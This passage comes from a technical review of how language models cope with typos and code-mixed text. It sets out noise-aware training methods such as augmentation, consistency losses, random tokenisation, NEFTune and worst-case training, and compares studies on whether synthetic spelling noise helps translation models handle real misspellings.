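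The gap between English and Hindi was smaller in larger models. From the 0.6-billion-parameter to the 13-billion-parameter version of mT5, the drop in inference scores on noisy text shrank from 10.2 points to 5.3 in English but stayed at 5.1 in Hindi. The Hindi test had only about two-thirds as many altered words per hundred, so each altered word lowered the largest model's score more in Hindi than in English. On this point, the two studies agree more than their main findings suggest.

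### African and Indian languages

For Hausa, a West African language, *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) found sizeable losses even in proprietary models. Noise lowered scores from 79% to 74% on exam questions, from 58% to 49% in arithmetic and from 73% to 64% in inference. The inference loss is 23% of the score above chance, so inference was not robust here either. The score for finding names fell the most, from 0.64 to 0.19. This task depends on word boundaries, which the noise damaged.

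Many people in India mix English with a local language and type both in Latin letters. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on seven tasks, using generated text of this kind in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in English and 61.2% on the most heavily mixed text. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 61.4% to 54.1%, and Mistral-3B from 37.2% to 19.7%. Claude and Gemini lost most of those points at the lightest level of mixing.

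These figures measure the loss from switching away from standard English, which combines a change of language with irregular spelling, so they are not comparable with losses from typos. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) found that three models made up more false information in both Hindi and mixed Hindi-English than in English when asked about the same facts. Some of the loss in mixed text may therefore come from the models' weaker Hindi. The Indi-RomCoM results seem to contain a mistake, because three models, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, have identical scores and margins at every level.

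### From small models to the strongest ones

Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off and on. They used four English tasks: reading comprehension, physical common sense, choosing how a text continues, and school arithmetic. They altered one letter in 10% of the words. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
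| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than the small open models, but its losses were still substantial. Some of its arithmetic losses may come from questions that a corrupted number had made unanswerable. But its biggest loss from wrong-key typos was in physical common sense, where numbers seldom matter and its score fell from 95% to 79%. Reasoning seemed to increase the losses. That difference could be partly chance, because each task had only 100 questions, but Lee and Lee also found that typos did more harm with reasoning in three of their four Korean-language comparisons.

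Results from Meta's Llama models suggest a larger benefit from size. Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 points on arithmetic when questions contained wrong-key typos and 28 when they contained swapped letters. Llama-3.3-70B, tested on 100 questions, lost about 1 and 13 points respectively. On a Chinese arithmetic test, the 70B model's score fell from 94% to 64%, but the "keyboard" errors in that test replaced characters with their neighbours in Unicode, a standard numbered list of characters. Nobody makes that mistake when typing, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles Chinese users' typing errors.

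Results on models with at most 13 billion parameters therefore predict reasonably well which tasks will suffer in stronger models, but they predict the size of the losses poorly. Swapped letters lowered arithmetic scores at every size tested, though larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. Evidence about languages is a weaker guide to stronger models. The tests of GPT-5.4 were in English, the tests of Claude and Gemini used text that mixed languages instead of text with typos, and none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. The 17.5% loss in Bengali was measured on Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a much stronger model might lose far less.

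## How models are trained on noisy text

The loss is a formula that gives each of a language model's predictions a number, with higher numbers for worse predictions. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower that number. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If the answer is a text, the loss is the sum of this quantity over its tokens.

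Noise-aware training methods change the formula or its input. In the table, *x* is the clean input, *x̃* is a noisy copy of it, *y* is the right answer and *L*(*x*, *y*) is the cross-entropy. *P*(*x*) is the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible answers, *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α is a weight the developer chooses.

| Method | Loss for one example |
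|---|---|
| Ordinary training | *L*(*x*, *y*) |
| Augmentation | *L*(*x*, *y*) + α *L*(*x̃*, *y*) |
| Consistency | *L*(*x*, *y*) + α *D*(*P*(*x*), *P*(*x̃*)) |
| Random tokenisation | *L*(*s*, *y*), where *s* is a new random split of *x* at each step |
| Embedding noise | *L*(*e* + ξ, *y*), where *e* is the token vectors of *x* and ξ is a new random vector at each step |
| Worst-case training | the largest *L*(*x̃*, *y*) among all noisy copies within a set budget |

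### Adding misspelled copies

Augmentation adds noise to some of the inputs and keeps the correct answers. It can add a noisy copy of every example, as in the table, or replace a share *q* of the examples with noisy versions. The two methods have the same effect on average if the noisy copies have weight α = *q*/(1 − *q*) relative to the clean ones, so replacing half of the examples is equivalent to weighting clean and noisy copies equally.

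*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used the half-and-half version to fine-tune a decision model in Portuguese and English. Compared with the same training without noise, this raised accuracy on noisy text from 93.0% to 94.6% in Portuguese and by 0.8 points in English. The Portuguese gain closed about half the gap to the 96.4% that the model reached on clean text.

### Penalising answers that change

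Consistency training adds a penalty when the model's predictions for the clean and noisy versions of a text differ. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) tested it alongside augmentation in *NAT* (Noise-Aware Training), using models that find names of people, places and organisations in English and German text.

Their noise generator may delete or replace each letter in a word, and may insert a new letter at the start, at the end or between any two adjacent letters. The three kinds of edit are equally likely, and the generator picks new letters at random. The altered word keeps its original label, on the assumption that a person could still read it.

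The measure *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model gives answer *j* the probability *p*ⱼ on the clean input and *q*ⱼ on the noisy one, the divergence is the sum of *p*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ) over all answers. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In name finding, the penalty sums the divergence over the words of the sentence.

A made-up example shows how the two losses differ. Suppose a model sorts customers' messages into complaints and everything else. The clean message is "The battery died after a week", the noisy copy is "The batery dide after a wek", and the right label is "complaint". The model gives that label a probability of 0.9 on the clean message and 0.6 on the noisy one, and α is 1.

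- The clean cross-entropy, which both methods include, is −ln 0.9 = 0.105.
- Augmentation adds the noisy cross-entropy, −ln 0.6 = 0.511, for a total of about 0.62.
- Consistency adds 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226, for a total of about 0.33.

Either way, the model can lower its loss by raising the 0.6. But suppose it had given "complaint" a probability of only 0.2 on both versions. The noisy cross-entropy would be 1.609 and would push the model strongly towards the right label. The consistency penalty would be zero, because the model makes the same wrong prediction on both versions, so a model trained with that penalty would be corrected only by the clean cross-entropy.

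The table shows Namysl and colleagues' English results for two language models, BERT and ELMo. The scores are F1, which combines the share of names the system finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The scanning errors imitate those of a real text-recognition program, and the misspellings come from Belinkov and Bisk's list.

| Model and test text | Ordinary | Augmentation | Consistency |
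|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 90.9 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| BERT, scanning errors | 68.2 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| BERT, misspellings | 65.7 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| ELMo, original | 92.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| ELMo, scanning errors | 72.9 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| ELMo, misspellings | 71.0 | 82.3 | 81.5 |

Augmentation recovered between 39% and 58% of the points lost to the errors. This is a good result, since the language models stayed frozen and only the layers on top of them learned from noisy text. Augmentation usually scored slightly higher than consistency, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Both penalties had a weight of 1, and at equal weights the consistency penalty can be much weaker, as in the example above (0.226 against 0.511). Namysl and colleagues call their settings rather arbitrary.

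Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning, a 2024 method for large language models, uses both penalties at once. As *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes it, the loss has separate weights for the clean cross-entropy, the perturbed cross-entropy and a Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs. That divergence compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two. It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence can grow without limit, so a single garbled example can't dominate the training. In the battery example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be 0.063. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports that the method recovers much of the performance lost to perturbed prompts, but those perturbations were synonyms, paraphrases and sound-alike phrases, not typos.

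The consistency penalty compares the model's outputs only with each other, so it doesn't require correct answers, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out in its general definition. A developer could apply it to unlabelled text, which is much easier to get. But the penalty would be zero for a model that gave the same answer to every question, so the loss must also include the cross-entropy on clean text.

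### Splitting words at random

Random tokenisation varies how the tokeniser splits the text without changing the spelling. *Subword Regularization* (2018) introduced it for translation, using a special tokeniser that draws a new split each time a sentence appears in training. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) presented a simpler method that works with ordinary byte-pair encoding.

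1. Split the word into single characters.
2. List all the merges that the tokeniser could now apply, and strike each one off the list with probability *p*.
3. Apply the highest-ranking merge that is left.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

With *p* = 0 this is ordinary tokenisation, and with *p* = 1 every character stays separate. At the usual value of 0.1, "unrelated" might stay whole on one pass and be split into "un", "rel" and "ated" on another. The model goes back to ordinary splits after training, so using it takes hardly any extra time. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) does something similar for BERT's tokeniser by randomly removing entries from its vocabulary.

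Random splits help with typos because a misspelled word breaks into fragments that rarely appear on their own in ordinary training. A common letter sequence appears mostly inside longer tokens, so the model gets little practice with the token for the sequence itself. Random splits provide that practice. In four translation tests with an error in about 10% of the words, they reduced the loss from typos by 28% to 44%, although the training text contained no added misspellings.

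Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tried training newer models on randomly split tokens. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 94.0% on normally split questions to 64.2% on randomly split ones. After fine-tuning with enough random splitting, it fell by half a point or less, and accuracy on normal splits was as good as with ordinary fine-tuning. When an attacker searched for the most harmful split, the best version scored 69.6% and the ordinary one 6.1%.

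These results are limited evidence about typos because the test questions were spelled correctly. The task was also unusual, since splitting a word into small pieces makes its letters easier to count. One version scored six points higher on random splits than on normal ones.

### Noise in the vectors

Training can also add noise after tokenisation, to the vectors the model looks up for each token. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) does this during instruction tuning. For every entry of these vectors, it draws a random number uniformly from between −1 and 1, multiplies it by α/√(*Ld*) and adds the result to the entry. *L* is the number of tokens, *d* is the length of each vector and α here sets the strength of the noise. For 100 tokens with vectors of 4,096 numbers and α = 5, each entry changes by at most 5/640, or about 0.008.

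NEFTune was designed to improve a model's answers, not its robustness to typos. When Jain and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 29.8% of the time. With NEFTune, this rose to 64.7%. On three better instruction datasets, the gain was 8 to 9 percentage points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change. The team thinks noise helps because it keeps the model from copying the exact wording and length of the training answers. Models tuned with NEFTune also wrote longer answers, which judges tend to prefer, but the team argues that length alone does not account for the gain.

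### Why small noise acts as a penalty on sensitivity

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives a classic explanation of why this kind of noise can help. It shows that adding a little random noise to the input has the same effect as penalising the model for reacting strongly to small changes in that input.

Take a model with one output *y*(*x*), a target *t* and the squared error ½(*y* − *t*)². Add noise ξ to the input numbers *x*ᵢ, and assume that each ξᵢ averages zero, has variance η² and is independent of the others. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

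*y*(*x* + ξ) ≈ *y* + Σ ξᵢ *y*ᵢ + ½ ΣΣ ξᵢ ξⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ

where *y*ᵢ and *y*ᵢⱼ are the first and second derivatives of *y*. Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ vanish because the noise averages zero, and the products ξᵢξⱼ leave η² when *i* = *j* and nothing otherwise. Ignoring higher powers of the noise, the average error is

½(*y* − *t*)² + ½η² Σ *y*ᵢ² + ½η² (*y* − *t*) Σ *y*ᵢᵢ

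(Bishop's paper prints half this coefficient for the last term, which makes no difference because the term drops out.) At the minimum, *y* equals the average target for that input, apart from a correction about the size of η². The difference *y* − *t* therefore averages out to something of that size, and the last term shrinks to the order of η⁴, which is negligible. This leaves

½(*y* − *t*)² + ½η² Σ (∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ)²

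The second part penalises the output's sensitivity to each input and grows with the noise variance, η². For the simplest model, *y* = *wx*, it equals ½η²*w*², so noise pulls the weight towards zero. Bishop derives a similar penalty for cross-entropy.

NEFTune's noise fits these assumptions fairly well, but a typo does not. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) gives the example of "card", a single token that becomes two, "c" and "rd", when the "a" is deleted. The vectors for these tokens may be far from the vector for "card", so the change isn't small, and a Taylor expansion around the clean input is a poor guide to the model's output on the misspelled one. The extra token also shifts every later token by one place, so ξ can't be defined as a position-by-position difference between the two inputs. Finally, unlike Bishop's noise, the possible typos in "card" don't average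 out to no change.

Training on typos can still work, but for a different reason. The model has to learn what particular sets of fragments stand for, and being less sensitive to small changes in the vector for "card" does not help it learn what "c" and "rd" mean together. There is some evidence that models do learn this. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) found that fine-tuning translation models on faulty text moved their internal representations of the faulty words closer to those of the correct ones.

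### Training on the worst error

Worst-case training looks for the change to the input that raises the loss most, within a size limit, and trains the model on it. If the limit applies to the vectors that represent the text, a quick way to find a harmful change is to compute the gradient of the loss and move every number in the vectors by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. Random noise of the same size changes the loss much less, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient.

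A budget can also limit the number of letter edits (the Levenshtein distance), as in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). Cohen and colleagues allow one edit per text. For each example, their program picks one of seven kinds of edit at random, such as deleting or doubling a letter, and applies it at every possible position. It then uses the gradient to estimate which version would raise the loss most. This estimate assumes a small change, so it may miss the worst edit, but it avoids running the model on every version.

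The table compares the methods by the accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on 1,000 clean examples to classify the relation between two words.

| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| NEFTune | 89.1% | 61.2% | 57.2% | 69.4% |
| Worst-case change to vectors | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
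| Worst-case letter edits | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

Adding noise to the vectors, whether random or worst-case, hardly helped with damaged words. This is consistent with typos falling outside the region where Bishop's argument holds. Training on worst-case letter edits gained four to six points, but the test used the same kinds of edit, and the comparison included no model trained on randomly chosen letter edits. The gain may therefore come mainly from exposure to misspelled words rather than from the search for the worst ones.

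Training with worst-case changes to the vectors can also help a model learn a task from little data. On a small set of bank customers' questions, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 17 to 19 points when words were missing, replaced or swapped. Accuracy on clean questions rose even more, by 23.6 points, so the model had mainly learned the task better.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, extend the idea of a sensitivity penalty to letters. They train a text classifier so that each letter edit can change its output by only a limited amount. If the top answer scores far enough above the others, this limit proves that no single edit can change the answer, without the need to test every edit. On a news-topic test, the method guaranteed a correct answer for 38.8% of the texts against any one edit and for 13.9% against any two. Real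 typos are rarely the worst possible ones, so accuracy on them would be higher, but the guarantee is still too weak to be very useful in practice.

### The choices that matter

A developer sets both the weight of the noisy examples and the density of errors within them. Namysl and colleagues got the best results with noise levels of 10% to 30% and a weight α between 0.5 and 2. At a weight of 5, scores on the original text fell. Provilkov and colleagues found that models trained with a high *p* could not translate normally split text, because their training text had been cut almost into single letters. Cohen and colleagues found that accuracy was even more sensitive to the size of vector changes. Their best setting raised accuracy on the bank questions from 66.4% to 72.9%, but changes ten times as large lowered it to 63.0% and changes a hundred times as large to 4.4%.

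Training usually passes over the same examples several times. The program can draw new errors on each pass or make one noisy copy at the start and reuse it. The choice makes no difference if the model sees each example only once. Bishop's argument requires fresh noise, since it averages over many random draws. With a fixed copy, the model may memorise that "batery" means "battery" and learn little about other misspellings. Fresh noise takes little compute when a simple rule generates it, but more when a language model writes the noisy versions. Cohen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write several variants of each example in advance, and on each pass they trained on whichever variant had the highest loss.

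Training on a mixture of error types seems safer than training on a single type. Tao and colleagues trained models that turn sentences into vectors for comparing their meaning. Training on wrong characters helped only with wrong characters, while a mixture of wrong characters, keyboard slips and word-level noise protected against them just as well and also kept the model robust to missing words. The training errors need not closely match real ones. When Namysl and colleagues replaced random training errors with ones that followed the scanning software's actual error rates, scores on scanned text improved slightly at most.

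Most of the evidence favours adding noise during fine-tuning, which also takes far less compute than pre-training. In Steger and colleagues' experiments, random splits made a tiny model only mildly robust when used in pre-training, but much more robust when used in fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues traced the ability to cope with odd splits to the first stage of instruction tuning, when the model learns from example answers. Tao and colleagues warn against waiting until after fine-tuning to add noise. When they trained the last four layers of fine-tuned models on noisy text, accuracy on the models' tasks fell to nearly zero. Smaller adjustments avoided this drop but gained only 5 to 8 points on a sentiment test, so the size of the adjustments was at least part of the problem.

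The answers in the training data should generally be clean, since a model trained to produce misspelled answers will learn to misspell. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that wrong labels did the most harm in every task and model, while typos and grammatical errors sometimes helped slightly. Splitting words at random is a partial exception, because it leaves the answer correctly spelled. With 250,000 training sentences, Provilkov and colleagues got their best translations by randomly splitting both the source and the target (28.4 BLEU, against 26.9 for ordinary training). With 16 million, splitting only the source scored 34.8, ordinary training 34.4, and splitting both 33.7.

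### The cost on clean text

Training on noisy text can make a model worse on text without errors, partly because typos create ambiguity. If the training data often contain "form" as a misspelling of "from", the model has to allow for both meanings even when the writer meant "form". However, noise also makes it harder for the model to memorise the training examples, which can improve performance on clean text when the training set is small.

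In the studies that measured the effect, training on noisy text lowered scores on clean text by between zero and about ten points. Across Namysl and colleagues' eight combinations of model and data, scores on the original text changed by between −0.6 and +0.6 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found no loss in either language. Tao and colleagues state that noise during instruction tuning left clean accuracy within a point of the result from ordinary tuning, but their figures show this in only two of four cases. In the other two, accuracy fell from 90% to 87% on sentiment and from 76% to 72% on news topics. The largest loss was in Si and colleagues' test of Chinese reading comprehension. The sound-alikes in their training text are real characters with other meanings, and this ambiguity may well have caused the loss.

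The effects of worst-case training are harder to predict. Cohen and colleagues trained small Llama models on only 200 examples to test FreeLB and SMART, two older methods that search for harmful changes to the vectors. On a reading comprehension test, FreeLB lowered the score on clean questions from 58.9% to 57.0%, and SMART lowered it to 52.6%. Both also did worse than ordinary training on questions with errors. On a test about tweets, however, FreeLB raised the clean score from 68.1 to 76.6.

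Training on noisy text can lower a model's scores on clean text, and a developer can limit this loss by measuring it during training. Namysl and colleagues decided when to stop training by averaging the clean and noisy scores on held-out text, though the average can rise even when the clean score falls. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used a stricter rule, counting noise training as a success only if accuracy rose on noisy text and the results ruled out a loss of more than two points on clean text.

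## Whether random noise prepares a model for real spelling mistakes

Noise-aware training would be much more practical if random spelling errors, which a program can produce in any language, prepared a model for real ones. Two studies of small translation models reached opposite conclusions. Belinkov and Bisk found that training on random errors gave almost no protection against real ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, by Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues at Facebook, found that it could recover up to half of the translation quality lost to real errors.

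Both teams trained their translation models on the same collection of translated TED talks, with about 122,000 training sentences in Czech, 210,000 in German and 235,000 in French. They used no other training data, so the models were exposed to few misspellings beyond the ones the teams added.

### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

Earlier work gave some reason to doubt that training on one kind of error would protect a model against another. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) trained models to label the grammatical forms of English words, using artificial errors rather than real misspellings. Training on swapped neighbouring letters raised accuracy on scrambled words by about 10% but slightly lowered it on words with randomly replaced letters. Training on replaced letters helped with all three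 kinds of error.

Belinkov and Bisk tested both random noise and real spelling mistakes. For each kind of error, they trained a model on a damaged copy of the training text instead of the clean text, then tested it on every kind. The table shows BLEU scores for their French model, which reads each word as a sequence of letters. "Scrambled" means that all the letters in a word are in random order.

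| Trained on | Clean text | Swapped letters | Scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled + keyboard | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
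| Keyboard + natural | 38.5 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 38.6 | 34.7 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model did well on the errors it had trained on and usually badly on the others. The model trained on scrambled words also handled swapped letters well, because swapping letters is a mild form of scrambling. But it scored 3.1 on keyboard typos, lower than the model trained without noise.

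Belinkov and Bisk examined the models' weights to find out how the models coped with scrambling. Each model builds a word's vector with 1,000 filters, each covering six neighbouring letters and responding to particular patterns in them. After training on scrambled words, the filters gave nearly the same weight to all six positions, so the model treated a word more or less as an unordered set of letters. A keyboard typo changes that set by replacing one of the letters, which scrambling does not do.

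Results from another of their models support this explanation. The model averages the vectors of a word's letters, so it ignores letter order. Trained on clean French, it scored 34.3 on scrambled words, but only 4.3 on keyboard typos and 12.6 on natural errors.

No model trained only on synthetic noise performed well on real misspellings. The best French score was 18.7, after training on both scrambled words and keyboard typos. This was 1.3 points higher than training without noise, a recovery of about 5% of the 25 points lost to misspellings. The same mixture raised the German score by 1.6 points, but no synthetic noise helped in Czech.

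The model trained on a mixture of all three kinds of noise had the best average over the tests in every language, but the French average is weak evidence for the mixture. It was 35.7, compared with 35.5 for the model trained on only scrambled words and keyboard typos, even though that model scored 13 points lower on real misspellings. The average gives more weight to rearranged letters, which appear in three of the six test sets (the table leaves out one, with only the inner letters shuffled), than to natural errors, which appear in just one.

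### Why training on real errors damaged clean text

Training on natural errors gave the best score on natural errors, 36.0, but lowered the score on clean text from 42.5 to 28.8. Oddly, the model translated misspelled text better than correct text in all three languages. In German, it scored 34.6 on misspelled text and 25.8 on clean text.

This is probably because the program replaced every word that had a misspelling in its list. The French list covered about 40% of the words in the training text, many of them very common, so the model would rarely have seen their correct spellings and would have found much of the correct text unfamiliar. When the training data mixed keyboard typos with natural errors, the program used the list in only about half of the sentences, and the model scored 38.5 on clean text, which fits this explanation.

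The score of 36.0 probably also exaggerates how well the model would handle real misspellings in general. The training and test errors came from the same list, which had an average of 2.7 misspellings for each French word it covered, so the model had usually seen the exact misspelling before. Belinkov and Bisk found that synthetic noise raised the share of test words that were new to the model, while natural noise left it about the same as in clean text.

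This experiment shows that a model can learn a list of misspellings, which is useful if users keep making the same ones. It can't show whether training on some real misspellings helps with others. A fairer test would have used some misspellings of each word for training and the rest for testing.

### Training with four random edits

Karpukhin and colleagues included no natural errors in training. Each time the model saw a training sentence, their program gave each word a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of each of four edits: deleting a letter ("whle" for "whale"), inserting one ("wxhale"), replacing one ("whalz") or swapping two neighbours ("wahle"). The program chose letters and positions at random, without imitating keyboard typos.

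The team then inserted real misspellings into the test text at several rates. The table gives the results in BLEU. The misspellings lowered the scores, and the last column shows how much of that loss the noise training recovered.

| Language | Words misspelled | Clean training | Noise training | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 | – |
| German | 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 | 54% |
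| German | 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 | 50% |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | 39.9 | – |
| French | 13.5% | 30.5 | 34.1 | 39% |
| French | 53.7% | 11.5 | 19.4 | 28% |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 | – |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.3 | 24.9 | 19% |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.6 | 18.9 | 21% |

The gains in German and French are substantial, and the changes on clean text are small enough to be due to chance. The middle row for each language matters most in practice, because few people misspell 40% of their words. At the lower error rates in those rows, noise training added 3.4 points in German and 3.6 in French, but only 0.6 in Czech.

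Czech probably gained less because its errors, which come from learners' essays, look less like random edits. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) found that the same four kinds of edit could produce 80% of Belinkov and Bisk's natural errors in German, 70% in French and 64% in Czech. The languages rank in the same order by how much of their loss was recovered, but three languages are too few to establish a pattern.

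### Which edits helped

In an ablation, Karpukhin and colleagues also trained German models on one kind of edit at a time and on all kinds but one. The scores are for the test with the most misspellings.

| Edit | Training on this edit alone | Training on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Replacement | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

The model scored 12.5 without noise training and 23.3 when trained with all four edits. Deletion was the most useful edit. It gave the largest gain on its own, and without it the other three edits together did no better than insertion alone. Leaving out swaps made almost no difference. The same general pattern held in French and Czech.

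Replacement slightly lowered the score when used alone, but leaving it out of the mixture also lowered it, by 3.1 points. The edits evidently interact, so adding up their separate effects is a poor way to predict a mixture's effect.

The ablation compares the four edits fairly, but it doesn't fully explain why the mixture did so much better than deletion alone. Training with a single edit damaged 10% of the words, while the full mixture damaged 40%, so the improvement from 17.4 to 23.3 could come from more variety or from more errors. A model trained with deletions in 40% of the words would have helped to separate these explanations.

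### Why the two studies disagreed

The studies differ in at least four ways that could matter.

| | Belinkov and Bisk | Karpukhin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic errors | Rearranged letters, keyboard typos | Deletions, insertions, replacements, swaps |
| Words left clean in training | Few or none, apart from short words | About 60% |
| Errors on each pass through the text | The same | New |
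| Type of model | Recurrent network | Transformer |

The choice of edits explains much of the disagreement. None of Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic errors changes the length of a word, but many real misspellings do. In their sample of about 40 German errors, 34% came from pronunciation and 32% were missing letters. Some of the pronunciation errors also drop a letter, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless") and "gekrigt" for "gekriegt" ("got"). Random deletion can therefore produce more than the 32% classed as missing letters, without any knowledge of German pronunciation.

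If deletion is left out, the two sets of German results look rather similar. Karpukhin and colleagues' other three edits together gained 2.5 points on natural errors, compared with 1.6 for Belinkov and Bisk's best synthetic mixture. Training on replaced letters alone did not help in either study. The German tests had nearly the same share of misspelled words, about 40%, so this comparison is reasonable, if rough. (The French and Czech tests differed more.)

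Karpukhin and colleagues offer a reason why deletion and insertion help. Their model processes words with filters that respond to patterns of neighbouring letters. Adding or removing a letter changes the distances between the letters on either side of it, so the filters must learn to recognise a word even when parts of it have moved. Replacing a letter leaves every other letter in place, so it doesn't train the filters to do this.

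But the edits can't be the whole explanation. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the same type of model as Belinkov and Bisk on all four edits, in the proportions found among the natural errors, which should have worked better than a mixture chosen without looking at real misspellings. Yet the German score on natural errors rose only from 17.2 to 20.2, recovering about a fifth of the loss. The model recovered 13% of the loss in French and 5% in Czech. In every language, the score on clean text fell by more than the score on natural errors rose, with drops of 3.1 to 4.1 points.

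Keeping some of the training text clean probably prevents most of that drop in accuracy on clean text. When Heigold and colleagues tested noise training on German-to-English translation, they left half of the training sentences clean. Their character-level model's score on clean text hardly changed (30.7 before, 30.6 after), while its score on a mixture of synthetic errors rose from 21.1 to 28.5. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a German model on clean text together with the most harmful edits they could find, and it also kept its clean score, 31.8, while reaching 21.7 on natural errors. Neither result shows how much the clean words contributed to the gain on real misspellings. Karpukhin and colleagues' ablation doesn't show this either, because at least 60% of the words were clean in every run.

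Neither team compared training on one fixed noisy copy of the text with generating new errors on each pass. A model can memorise the misspellings in a fixed copy. But each occurrence of a word gets its own random errors, so a word that appears a thousand times will still have many different misspellings. New errors would therefore mainly help with rare words.

The effect of model type is also untested. A transformer might make better use of the rest of the sentence to identify a damaged word, but finding out would require training both types of model on identical noise. For now, the evidence supports a narrower version of Belinkov and Bisk's conclusion. Training on text with rearranged letters, or with letters replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard, does little to prepare a small model for real misspellings. Training on text with deleted and inserted letters helps, but how much depends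 on the language and other training choices.

### The limit: text from social media

Both teams tested on carefully edited talks into which a program had inserted real misspellings without regard to context. They called these errors natural, but the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) calls them *hybrid* noise and reserves "natural" for errors in the texts where people made them.

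Michel and Neubig (2018) built such a test in *MTNT*. They collected comments in English, French and Japanese from the discussion site Reddit and had professionals translate them. They chose comments to which a language model trained on clean text assigned low probability, and English and French comments also had to contain at least one unknown word. According to *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (2021), the WMT conference used this dataset in its 2019 and 2020 robustness contests.

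On these comments, Karpukhin and colleagues' noise training made no clear difference. The English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6, while the French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1. They tried only one noise recipe and call the result preliminary.

This is weak evidence against noise training as a remedy for typos, because Reddit comments contain fewer typos than one might expect. Michel and Neubig's spell checker found 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words in English, though that is about ten times the rate in a standard news test. In the tests with inserted misspellings, a rate of 2.4% lowered the German model's score by only 1.5 points, and noise training recovered just 0.2. At a rate of 3.3%, it recovered 1.2 points for the French model. Even if noise training worked as well on Reddit's typos as on inserted ones, the gain might be too small to notice.

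Most of the difficulty in Reddit comments comes from slang, new words, emojis, dialect and words borrowed from other languages rather than from spelling mistakes. French users, for example, shorten "catholique" to "catho", which removes five letters, while the training noise changed only one letter or swapped two. Many writers also choose "catho" for style, so a model has to learn it as a word.

Part of the problem is in the output. Michel and Neubig found that their French-to-English model wrote "it is not" and "I do not" too often, and "it's" and "I don't" too rarely. A model could get the meaning of every comment right and still lose points for this formality, which adding typos to its input would not reduce.

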